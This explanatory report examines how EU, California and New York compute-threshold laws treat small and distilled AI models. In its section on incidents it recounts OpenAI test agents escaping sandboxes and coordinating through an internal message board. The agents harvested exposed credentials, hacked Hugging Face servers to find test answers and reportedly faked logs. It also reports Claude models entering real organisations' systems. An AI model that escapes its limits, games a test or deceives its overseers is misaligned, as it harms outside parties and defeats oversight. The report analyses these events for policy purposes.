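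Anyone who trains or starts to train such a model is a frontier developer. Frontier developers must publish a short report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days.

The heavier duties apply only to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarize their risk assessments, and regularly report to the state on the risks of using their models internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These duties don't cover a startup with a 10^26 FLOP model but little revenue, or a rich company whose models all stay below the compute threshold.

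No California official can designate a model that falls below 10^26. But in the findings at the start of the law, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that this may require more legislation.

The California Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but for now it can only recommend changes. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training if a definition will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check this. Both considerations favor counting operations over testing abilities.

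The wording does not clearly cover a company that lightly tunes someone else's frontier model. The modified model seems to qualify as a frontier model, because the total includes the original training run. But a frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power, and the company doing the tuning has used very little. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, had a separate threshold for this situation. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025), it would have covered anyone who fine-tuned an already covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

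### New York's distillation clause

New York briefly had a law that explicitly covered distillation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on December 19, 2025. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, as well as models made from such a model through "knowledge distillation" if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute. A distilled model could therefore be covered however few operations its own training used.

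According to *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, by Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues, knowledge distillation meant a supervised learning technique that uses a larger model or its output to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities".

Parts of the original act would have been hard to apply. VibeThinker-3B matches some much larger models in competition mathematics but trails them badly in science, so it is unclear whether its capabilities are "similar". A developer that used a frontier model only to score a smaller model's answers during reinforcement learning could have argued that this wasn't supervised learning. The act also applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models, so a small company distilling a single model would have been exempt.

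Hochul had signed the act on the condition that legislators amend it in 2026. On March 27 she signed the amendments, Senate Bill 8828. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, the amendments removed the distillation clause and the $100 million condition, and adopted California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word. California's $500 million revenue test replaced the spending test. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

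The stated reasons for the amendments are not specific to distillation. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* quotes the governor's December memorandum, in which she objects that the bill would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". The amendments addressed this by aligning the act with California's law, and the distillation clause may have been removed simply because California had no similar clause. Its removal is not evidence that New York officials examined distilled models and found them safe.

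### Illinois and the federal order of 2023

Illinois has since become the third state with a frontier law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says all three laws are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. If Illinois defines a frontier model the way California and New York do, a distilled model will fare the same there.

The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until the Commerce Department set its own criteria. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that the order did not address distillation and that it was unclear whether fine-tuning counted. No known model had exceeded the threshold by the end of 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

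### One student under every law

DeepSeek's largest student built on a Qwen model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, makes a good test case. It is Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, tuned on R1's roughly 800,000 samples.

The companies report that the base model has 32.5 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, and that DeepSeek-V3, on which R1 is built, uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The remaining figures are assumptions: samples average 5,000 tokens, training makes two passes through them, and nine samples are discarded for each one kept.

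| Part of the work | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the base model | 6 × (3.25 × 10^10) × (1.8 × 10^13) | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| Tuning it on R1's samples | 6 × (3.25 × 10^10) × (8 × 10^9) | 1.6 × 10^21 |
| Having R1 write the samples | 2 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^10) | 3.0 × 10^21 |
| Pretraining the teacher | 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero | a fifth of the teacher's pretraining (Epoch AI's estimate) | 0.7 × 10^24 |

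The assumptions about the samples hardly matter. Even if the samples were four times as long, tuning would still take less than 0.2% of the base model's compute.

The Commission's method gives 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the European line. This is a fairly safe result. Alibaba would have had to train the base model on about 51 trillion tokens, nearly three times the stated amount, to reach 10^25 with that model alone. (Any private synthetic text in Alibaba's training data would add something.)

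With the teacher included, the total is 7.5 × 10^24, still below 10^25. If R1's own reinforcement learning took as much compute as R1-Zero's, the total would be about 8.1 × 10^24. If the true figure were a quarter higher than that, it would exceed the threshold. Mistakenly using all 671 billion of the teacher's parameters, instead of the 37 billion active for each token, would overestimate the compute and put the teacher alone at 6 × 10^25.

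Under European rules, DeepSeek probably isn't the distilled model's provider. Its tuning used about 0.04% of the base model's training compute, and a company that modifies a model must use more than 33% to count as its provider. Training the base model took well over 10^23 FLOP, so Alibaba has the basic duties for it. Because Alibaba released the model before August 2025, it has until August 2, 2027 to comply.

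The student's training compute is 3.5% of California's threshold, or 7.5% with the teacher's compute included. New York's original clause would not have covered the student either, because its teacher, R1, was far too small to count as a frontier model.

### The same student with a larger teacher

Suppose instead that the teacher took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train and uses 450 billion parameters for each token. Writing the samples then takes 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP, twelve times as much as before. The total under the Commission's method is still about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. If the teacher's training were included, the total would be about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, twenty times the European threshold and twice the American one.

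Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data would put this student over 10^25 FLOP only if the teacher model generated about 7 trillion tokens, which is on the scale of a pretraining dataset.

Distilling this student would have cost too little for New York's original act to cover it, although that act seems the most likely of the laws to apply, since the teacher now qualifies as a frontier model. Generating the samples and tuning the student takes about 3.8 × 10^22 FLOP. On H100 processors running at 40% of peak speed, that would take about 26,000 processor-hours and cost about $50,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. A developer that instead bought the 40 billion tokens from the teacher's owner, at an assumed $25 per million, would pay $1 million.

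At the same rental price, $5 million would buy about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly what it took to pretrain Qwen2.5-32B. The clause was suited to students that learn from a teacher throughout pretraining, like those of Busbridge and colleagues. It would not have covered students like DeepSeek's, so removing it changed little for them.

| Law | Line | What counts | Student of R1 | Student of the larger teacher |
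|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 (indicator) | Operations that update parameters | Above the line, but basic duties stay with Alibaba | Same |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 (presumption) | Base model, tuning, private synthetic data | Below the line; Commission could designate it | Same |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Original training run and later modifications | Below the line | Below the line |
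| New York, as signed in December 2025 | 10^26 and $100 million, or distillation above $5 million from such a model | Student's own training, or the teacher's status and the cost of distillation | Not covered, because R1 is below the line | Not covered, because the distillation is too cheap |
| New York, as amended in March 2026 | 10^26 | Same as California | Below the line | Below the line |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 | Training; unclear for fine-tuning | Below the line | Below the line |

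### The hidden teacher

Pistillo and Villalobos describe how a company could exploit the fact that the legal duties attached to a teacher model don't carry over to its student. The company would train a teacher above the compute threshold, never release it, and sell only a distilled model that stays below the threshold.

A company that kept its large teacher model private and released only a distilled model would avoid just some of California's requirements. Training a model with more than 10^26 operations makes a company a frontier developer even if it never releases the model, and a large frontier developer must assess the risks of internal use. The state would learn about the teacher, but the company wouldn't have to publish anything about the distilled model that people use.

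European law is less clear. The AI Act's duties begin when a provider places a model on the market. The European Commission's guidelines count internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to providing a product or service to others. Using a teacher model to generate training data for a commercial student model might qualify, but the guidelines don't address this case.

Pistillo and Villalobos wanted regulators to cover a student model whenever its teacher exceeds the compute threshold. When they wrote, neither the AI Act nor the American order addressed distillation. Six months later, the Commission took the opposite position in its guidelines on how to count a distilled model's compute.

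### Other gaps in the accounting

California and New York have published no comparable rules on what to count. Their definition covers training runs and modifications but doesn't mention synthetic data, so a developer could argue that having one model write text for another isn't training. The compute used to write that text is trivial for DeepSeek's student, but it would matter for a model pretrained largely on text that other models wrote.

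*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues that a total should include everything a developer spends on a project, including teacher models and abandoned attempts, because developers will otherwise move their spending into whatever is exempt. The paper's example is DeepSeek-V3, which reportedly cost under $6 million but had learned from an R1 model whose cost DeepSeek did not report.

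In that example, DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model, then used R1 to help train the finished V3. Adding the full totals for both models would therefore count the same pretraining twice.

Casper and colleagues would exempt open models and datasets that a developer gets free from others, because the compute behind them is often impossible to trace and anyone can use them anyway. DeepSeek would then leave out Alibaba's base model and count its own teacher, the reverse of what the Commission asks for. The two totals are close, about 4.0 × 10^24 and 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, although they include almost none of the same operations. With a proprietary teacher of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, Casper and colleagues' method would put the student above every threshold, while the Commission's would put it below all but the lowest. Neither method would count the large teacher's training if the teacher were another company's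 open-weight model.

Exempting open resources creates a loophole, because a company could publish a half-finished model and start counting compute from zero. Casper and colleagues suggest still counting anything the same developer released in roughly the previous six months. The Commission closes the loophole for models by always counting the compute used to train the model a developer builds on. The loophole remains for data, because a developer that publishes its synthetic data can exclude the compute used to generate it.

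Ansari notes that none of these laws counts the computation a model uses when it answers. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation per answer can improve performance as much as training with about 100 times the compute. By that estimate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 10^26. They doubt that many developers would do this just to avoid a threshold, because it makes every answer more expensive.

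A law that counted the computation behind a teacher model would be hard to apply when the teacher belongs to someone else, because a company that trains its student on answers bought from a closed model usually doesn't know how much computation went into that model. Casper and colleagues would accept reasonable estimates, but one such outside estimate for the Claude models fell by a factor of four after McCandlish's disclosure.

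## Incidents and disputes that tested the thresholds

About six months after SB 53 took effect, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. California's emergency services office, which receives incident reports under the law, concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in.

### How the models reached Hugging Face

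OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the events back to May 2026, when the company was training several research models with reinforcement learning. The models worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that mostly had no internet access. To install software, they could reach one internal service, Artifactory. On May 12 an agent (one running copy of a model with its own task) left a file there asking other agents for help. Agents gradually came to use Artifactory as a message board. Two weeks later an agent found a way to make the service send internet requests for it.

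The agents' activity crashed Artifactory on July 4. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board. OpenAI then resumed ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability.

By July 8 the agents had regained access to the message board and the internet. On July 10 one of them collected 14 Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed online. Over the next two days, agents looking for the answers to the test used two previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet, which cites an independent report involving METR.

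Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI's own security alert came on July 19, and the company disclosed its role two days later.

Much of the effort did not even help the agents cheat. Most of them already had the hidden answer, but they had read online that the grader also checked how a model had found it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

OpenAI (2026) calls the main model highly capable and comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading product at the time, so this was not a small model that had caught up with large ones. OpenAI also says it never intended to release the model. The incident therefore tests what the law covers, but provides little evidence of what tuning can do for small models.

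The incident shows how much can depend on things that a compute total doesn't measure. During one of the model's training runs, attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure became more common, and the training rewarded them. OpenAI says this may have contributed to the attack, but to find out whether the training caused the behavior, it would have to run the same model without that training. A FLOP total would include the training run but not show what the model learned from it. The agents in the incident also used a very large amount of reasoning on each task and pooled their work across separate tests, and no threshold counts that computation.

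### The compute line or the definition of an incident

SB 53 may not have covered the incident, either because the model was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP or because the event was not a "critical safety incident" as the law defines one. State officials have hinted at both reasons.

CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026) records the August 10 hearing. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was no secret that no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed, and called this the primary problem. The secondary problem, she said, was the very high level of harm that the law is concerned with. Jonathan Snow of the emergency services office later referred back to her remark and said that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold". She replied by listing several thresholds, including a "flat threshold", which is almost certainly a mistranscription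 of "FLOP threshold". Snow didn't say which one he meant.

Mission Local took Bauer-Kahan to be talking about "threat-level" thresholds for reporting an incident. That doesn't fit her argument, since she raised the level of harm separately, as her second point. But a spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", which does point to the definition of an incident.

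The California Legislature listed four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53, and the Hugging Face case clearly fails three of them.

| What the law makes reportable | The Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's parameters, causing death or injury | No known death or injury |
| A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm | Far below 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, as far as anyone knows |
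| A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but no known death or injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The fourth category excludes deception during a test designed to bring it out. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading seems too broad, because ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, and getting around OpenAI's own controls was not part of the task. The message board first appeared during training, before the test began. Mission Local also reports that the agents faked parts of their activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving the developer.

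Even so, a state official would have to decide that this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The model would also have to count as a frontier model under the law, and "comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol" doesn't establish whether its training compute exceeded 10^26 FLOP. The definition of an incident was therefore an obstacle to reporting whatever the model's size, and the compute threshold may have been another. Even with a lower threshold, the incident would have been reportable only under the fourth category.

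State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local he believes the earlier bill would have covered the incident. But SB 1047 was limited to very large models. Governor Newsom gave that as a reason for vetoing it, warning that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53, which he signed a year later, has the same limitation. According to the California Assembly's analysis of SB 53, legislators narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. They excluded models below the compute threshold, dropped a requirement for independent audits and raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million.

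With a duty to report in July, the state would not have learned of the attack much sooner, because the law allows 15 days and OpenAI went public within two days of its own alert. The earlier warning signs mattered more, namely the message board and the forbidden internet access that a team at OpenAI noticed in late May. If OpenAI had been required to report them, the state would have known by mid-June, about four weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

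### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but on August 21, 2026, it asked California to strengthen the law. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents while still training or testing them. OpenAI would define these incidents as conduct that could get past an outside party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

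That definition closely fits the Hugging Face attack. It probably would not have covered the agents' first weeks on the message board, when they were mostly breaking OpenAI's own rules. The changes Constantin lists also don't lower the compute threshold, so a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP could do the same thing without triggering the law.

In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, sees a possible commercial motive for OpenAI's request. He argues that the cost of monitoring would fall hardest on smaller developers and protect OpenAI from competition. OpenAI made a similar argument in 2025, when it was asking for fewer state requirements. Kimura adds that the protections may be necessary anyway. His concern applies mainly if California extends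 the rules to more companies, because those with lower revenue are already exempt from SB 53's heaviest duties.

At the August hearing, Anthropic's representative, Kyla Guru, asked whether California should lower its compute threshold now that less capable models were also doing dangerous things. She cited an example from Anthropic. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its test logs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered real organizations' systems. An outside evaluator had left an internet connection open, although the instructions told the models they had none. The organizations had names similar to those of the invented targets in the test. Guru said one of the models involved was not a frontier model, though she may not have been using the term in its legal sense.

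### What California's review recommended

In September Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws. California's Government Operations Agency wrote the report with advice from four outside experts, and the state published it on November 18. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out the main recommendations:

- The state would set minimum safety standards for all AI companies, and independent organizations would test models during training, development and deployment.
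- Companies would have to report more kinds of incident and prepare verified ways to shut their models down. In an emergency the state could order a shutdown.
- The state could limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

The announcement lists dozens of incidents in which models escaped from testing environments, but it doesn't specify which condition had kept the Hugging Face case outside SB 53. The proposals would widen incident reporting to address the narrow definition. They would also change which companies the law covers, as reactions collected in Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026) show. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI developers, welcomes the idea of classifying any company that spends heavily on AI research as a large frontier developer, whatever its revenue. Thomas Woodside of the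 Secure AI Project mentions a correction to the scope of existing state laws.

A spending test would catch a company that trains many models below 10^26 FLOP, if the law dropped its requirement that at least one model exceed that threshold. It would not catch a small company that tunes a capable model for little money. The legislature would have to turn these recommendations into law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to start in January 2027.

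### How common such incidents are

A single case can show that the law has a gap, but not how often models fall into it, because the public hears only about incidents that somebody detected and chose to disclose. Anthropic searched its logs because OpenAI had disclosed an incident, and Meta disclosed a break-in around the same time. Developers that have reported nothing may have had no incidents, not looked for them, or chosen not to disclose them.

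The number of logs Anthropic searched is at least known, and three cases in 141,000 is about one in 47,000. But that rate comes from one company's tests, where one evaluator's mistake led to the cases, and it doesn't show how often models misbehave elsewhere.

This is especially awkward for SB 53. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), describes the law as a way to produce evidence about AI risks on which later policy can build. If the law exempts the most serious loss of control that any developer has disclosed, that evidence will come from whichever companies volunteer it. The report says California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

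Guru also described how attackers combine weaker and stronger models. They break an attack into simple steps, give some to less capable open-weight models, and return to a frontier model to finish. If this is common, a small model can be useful in an attack without matching a large one, and the frontier model's developer will see only part of the attack. However, CalMatters' transcript contains no figures for this, and Anthropic sells closed models that compete with open ones.

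### Distillation without permission

Guru called distillation "a huge threat that is impacting us today". She was talking about other companies training their models on Claude's answers against Anthropic's wishes. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this to American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models.

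In July talks with the United States, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to the November 2026 Reuters report *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In the same report, an unnamed US official said the US government sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

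Neither side is disinterested, and the public evidence doesn't decide between them. In DeepSeek's own experiments, distillation did more for a small model than reinforcement learning alone. But R1-Zero, the company's first reasoning model, improved greatly with no worked examples in its reasoning training, so at least one Chinese developer could make large gains by other means. (Its base model may still have picked up some American models' answers in pretraining.)

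The timing of releases is little help in determining whether Chinese developers copied American models. Their models would follow the American ones by a few months whether they were copying or making the same discoveries with fewer chips. A better test would be to train one model twice, with and without the American models' answers, but only the accused companies could run it on their own models. If American companies managed to block the copying and the gap then widened, that would be weaker evidence that copying had helped.

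Unauthorized distillation makes a law based on training compute harder to apply, because neither developer has all the relevant information. The teacher's owner knows how much compute went into the teacher and may notice suspicious accounts, but can't see what the customer trains. The student's developer knows how much compute went into the student but not the teacher, and has a reason not to disclose the source, since that would mean admitting a breach of the teacher's terms. Some developers may not even know they are distilling, because chatbot answers posted on the web can end up in anyone's training data.

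Under the European counting rule, not knowing the details of the teacher model would rarely change the result, because the total includes the compute used to run the teacher but not to train it. Suppose a developer obtains 40 billion tokens from a closed model and knows only that it probably uses between 100 billion and 1 trillion parameters for each token. Even at 1 trillion, generating the text took less than 1% of the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations.

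If a rule covered every student model whose teacher exceeded 10^26 FLOP, uncertainty about the teacher's compute could easily change whether a student was covered. Nesov's estimate for Anthropic's Opus 4 models fell from above that line to below it after McCandlish's disclosure. A company that had trained a student on those models' answers would have gone from covered to exempt without any change to the student.

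## Whether to keep, repair or replace compute thresholds

How much that uncertainty matters depends on what a compute threshold is for. Legislators use thresholds to choose which models to examine first, to slow the spread of dangerous capabilities, and to spare small developers the cost of complying. Small models that match large ones weaken the case for some of these uses much more than for others.

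### What a threshold can do

Regulators can't examine every model, so they need an easy way to decide which ones to examine first. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends thresholds mainly for this purpose, because a model trained at a new scale may have abilities that nobody expected.

Small models do only limited harm to the use of compute thresholds for choosing which models to examine. On Epoch AI's index, small open-weight models have matched the scores of leading models 6 to 15 months after their release. A regulator who examines the strongest models will therefore usually see a general ability before a small model acquires it. The bigger problem is the level at which legislators have set the thresholds. If most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, as McCandlish wrote, then California's threshold misses some models that advanced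 the frontier.

Slowing the spread of a capability is much harder. According to the law-journal article, scrutiny of the most advanced models could give people time to prepare defenses before others can build models with the same capability. The article also cites research suggesting that better algorithms are worth a doubling of training compute every nine months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in two and a half years and 10^24 in five. The article estimates that post-training adds gains equivalent to 5 to 30 times the training compute. A fixed threshold may therefore cover the first model with a dangerous capability but will not cover later ones trained with less compute.

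Compute thresholds still work well for sparing small developers. Suppose again that an H100 processor costs $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its peak speed. A training run of 10^25 FLOP then takes about 7 million processor-hours and costs about $14 million, and one of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. Few university groups or young companies can afford the larger run. A small model that matches a large one doesn't change this, because its developer still falls below the threshold.

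But the exemption that protects harmless startups also covers startups with dangerous models. As the compute needed to train capable models falls, a threshold low enough to cover these models will also cover more small developers. Most of the proposed remedies face this conflict.

### The critics' case against each premise

The case for thresholds depends on the assumptions that more compute makes models more capable, that more capable models are riskier, and that developers know their compute totals in advance. Critics have disputed all three.

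The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between compute and ability is uncertain and changes quickly. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, an open-weight model from 2023, which the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later. Falcon has more than 22 times as many parameters as Llama, but its developers trained it on only 3.5 trillion tokens, so it used only about five times as much training compute (3.8 × 10^24 FLOP against 7.2 × 10^23, by the 6ND estimate).

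Regulators could handle that example by lowering the threshold every year or so, but this may not be enough, according to a post Epoch AI wrote with Google DeepMind's policy writers. Regular updates would keep a threshold accurate if developers were only getting better at pretraining. But they are also moving compute into reasoning training, synthetic data and reward models, and nobody knows well how much ability each of these adds or how they interact. Two developers could each use 5 × 10^24 FLOP and end up with very different models if one used almost all of it for pretraining and the other used half for reasoning training. Tools widen the difference further. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, makes a model far more useful for programming, without additional training, by giving it access to files and programs.

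Computation at run time is another way around the first premise. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, uses a rule of thumb in which a tenfold increase in the computation behind each answer is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pretraining. If C is the pretraining compute and k the factor by which computation per answer grows, then

$$\log_{10} C_{\text{effective}} = \log_{10} C + 0.7\,\log_{10} k$$

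For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times the usual computation per answer, the exponent becomes 24 + (0.7 × 4) = 26.8, which is about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Ord rounds this to 10^27. Based on the research he cites, the 0.7 could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1, so the result could be anywhere from 10^26 FLOP, which is California's threshold, to 10^28.

The rule can't hold for every model and task. Ord notes that many methods stop helping beyond some amount of computation, and that getting further takes skilled research. Extra computation also corrected a much larger share of VibeThinker-3B's errors in mathematics than in science. So Ord's argument is strong for mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, and weaker for abilities that depend on facts the model never learned.

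Ord also expects heavy use of run-time computation to make open-weight models less dangerous, because anyone who downloads one has to pay for the computation. That cost is a real obstacle with a large model. If an ordinary answer is 1,000 tokens long, one 10,000 times as long has 10 million tokens. A model that uses a trillion parameters for each token would need at least five and a half hours on an H100 to write it, while a 3-billion-parameter model would need at least one minute. The cost therefore protects people much less against small models, if small models can make use of that much computation.

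Hooker disputes the second premise, arguing that nobody has identified an amount of compute at which the risk changes. Setting a threshold such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP requires predicting which abilities appear at which scale, and she thinks researchers can't do that. Defenders of thresholds partly agree. The law-journal article says that some specialized scientific models need so little compute that a threshold may not be a practical way to restrict them. President Biden's 2023 order set a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the general one, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. But it is hard to verify how much of a model's training data was biological, and harder still to determine how much biological data makes a model trained on mixed data dangerous.

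The third premise has held up best. A developer knows how many processors it rents and for how long, but there is no industry standard for what to count in the total. Published estimates often cover only the final pretraining run. Epoch AI gives the example of Microsoft's phi-4, for which generating synthetic data took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining. The European Commission has settled many of these questions in its guidelines, which suggests that detailed rules can fix the problem. But a rule can't settle what a FLOP of reasoning training is worth compared with a FLOP of pretraining.

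### The defenders' replies

Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute is an imperfect measure of risk but still the best available way to find general-purpose models that deserve attention, because developers can measure it early, outsiders can verify it, and it correlates with ability. They would use it only as an initial filter. Crossing the threshold should lead to notification and testing, and the test results should determine what else the developer has to do.

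The law-journal article makes the same argument and adds that developers of the most advanced models can't easily avoid a threshold, because cutting compute usually makes a model weaker. Cloud companies already bill by the processor-hour, so their records could confirm a developer's figures.

Calling a threshold a filter answers the objection that some high-compute models are harmless, but it does little about small models that are as capable as large ones, because the filter leaves them out. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, 20 of them dangerous, and a threshold selects 30 models for testing, 15 of them dangerous. Tests will clear the 15 harmless models, at some cost to their developers. But nobody will test the five dangerous models below the threshold, so that error is never corrected.

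A better reply for distilled models is that a threshold doesn't need to cover every small model as long as it covers the models they learn from. If a teacher model was trained with enough compute to cross the threshold, its developer has already had to test it and report on it, so officials know roughly what its students might learn before those students exist.

This reply has some merit. The most capable small models of 2025 and 2026 learned from much stronger ones, and knowing what a teacher model can do gives defenders more time to prepare. However, the reply assumes that the law covers the teacher, and in at least three situations it wouldn't.

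**A teacher model can itself fall below the compute thresholds.** Training DeepSeek's R1 took an estimated 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half of the European threshold and 4% of the Californian one. The smaller models trained on its outputs still beat GPT-4o by a wide margin in mathematics. By McCandlish's account, many of Anthropic's 2026 models could also serve as teachers without being treated as frontier models under California's law.

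A company outside Europe could train a large teacher model, keep it outside Europe and sell Europeans only the smaller student model trained from it, and the AI Act might never apply to the teacher. If the company instead publishes the teacher's parameters, anyone can use them to train students, including people in countries with no such law. An American or European regulator would have little power to inspect the teacher before it was published.

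R1-Zero improved greatly without learning from another model's worked solutions. A model can also learn from a more powerful version of itself. Ord describes how DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. The network proposed moves, and a search procedure used it thousands of times to look ahead, which produced much better play than the network alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search produced, and repeated the process with the improved network.

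Within three days, AlphaGo Zero had won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that defeated the world champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days it reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, compared with a little over 3,000 for the best human players. Most of its strength depended on search, but the network alone, which had learned from a random start, was still rated 3,055, about the level of a professional.

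Ord thinks language models might improve in the same way, though he lists several reasons why they might not. Go has clear rules and a definite winner, which most tasks lack. Teachers have also worked better for small models so far. DeepSeek found that distillation gave better results than reinforcement learning alone. Models that improve without a teacher are therefore a serious gap in the argument but, on the published evidence, probably a smaller one in practice than teachers that fall below the compute threshold.

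Even when the law applies to the teacher model, it applies only to the first developer to have a capability. The teacher's safeguards and its developer's duties don't pass to the student or its developer. A threshold can serve as a warning that a capability is likely to spread, but others have to act on it.

### Counting the teacher's compute

The most direct repair is to add the teacher's training compute to the student's total, or to cover every student whose teacher exceeds the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos favored the second option, to stop developers from using a hidden teacher to avoid the rules.

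The strongest objection is that such a rule would cover far too many models. If ChatGPT was above the threshold, the rule would cover the imitation models that Gudibande and colleagues studied, which had copied little more than its style. It might also cover any model whose pretraining text includes a lot of chatbot answers from the web. To avoid this, a legislator has to add a condition about how much the student model learned, as New York did with the phrase "similar or equivalent capabilities" in its short-lived distillation clause. But testing that condition means measuring the student's capabilities, which compute thresholds are supposed to make unnecessary at the first stage.

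The rule would also depend on information that the student's developer often lacks. It is workable when one company owns both models, but when the teacher belongs to someone else, developers benefit from not asking where their data came from. And it would not have covered DeepSeek's student, whose total compute stays below 10^25 FLOP even with R1's included.

### Lowering the line

A regulator can also keep the current way of counting compute and lower the threshold. The law-journal article suggests a "safety buffer" for gains from post-training. If post-training can improve a model as much as a 30-fold increase in training compute would, the threshold has to be about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to catch everything equivalent to an untuned model trained with 10^26 FLOP. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student model, at 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, would just exceed that threshold.

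That figure would soon be out of date as well. The article discusses "effective compute", which adjusts the count for better algorithms, as economists adjust prices for inflation. If efficiency doubled every nine months, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would fall to 10^25 / 16 ≈ 6 × 10^23 FLOP three years later. At the prices assumed above, a company could reach that for less than $1 million, so the threshold would no longer spare small developers. The adjustment also requires agreement on how fast algorithms are improving, and there is no agreed way to calculate that, especially if some methods help large models more.

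Ord himself suggests a narrower repair, which would cover models above 10^26 FLOP of pretraining, plus those above a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24, if their developers have trained them to benefit from long reasoning. This would cover DeepSeek's student but probably not VibeThinker-3B, since by the 6ND estimate a 3-billion-parameter model reaches 10^24 FLOP only after about 56 trillion tokens. Ord objects that the rule would be more complicated and less clear-cut. Developers now train most leading models to reason, so the lower threshold would effectively become the main one.

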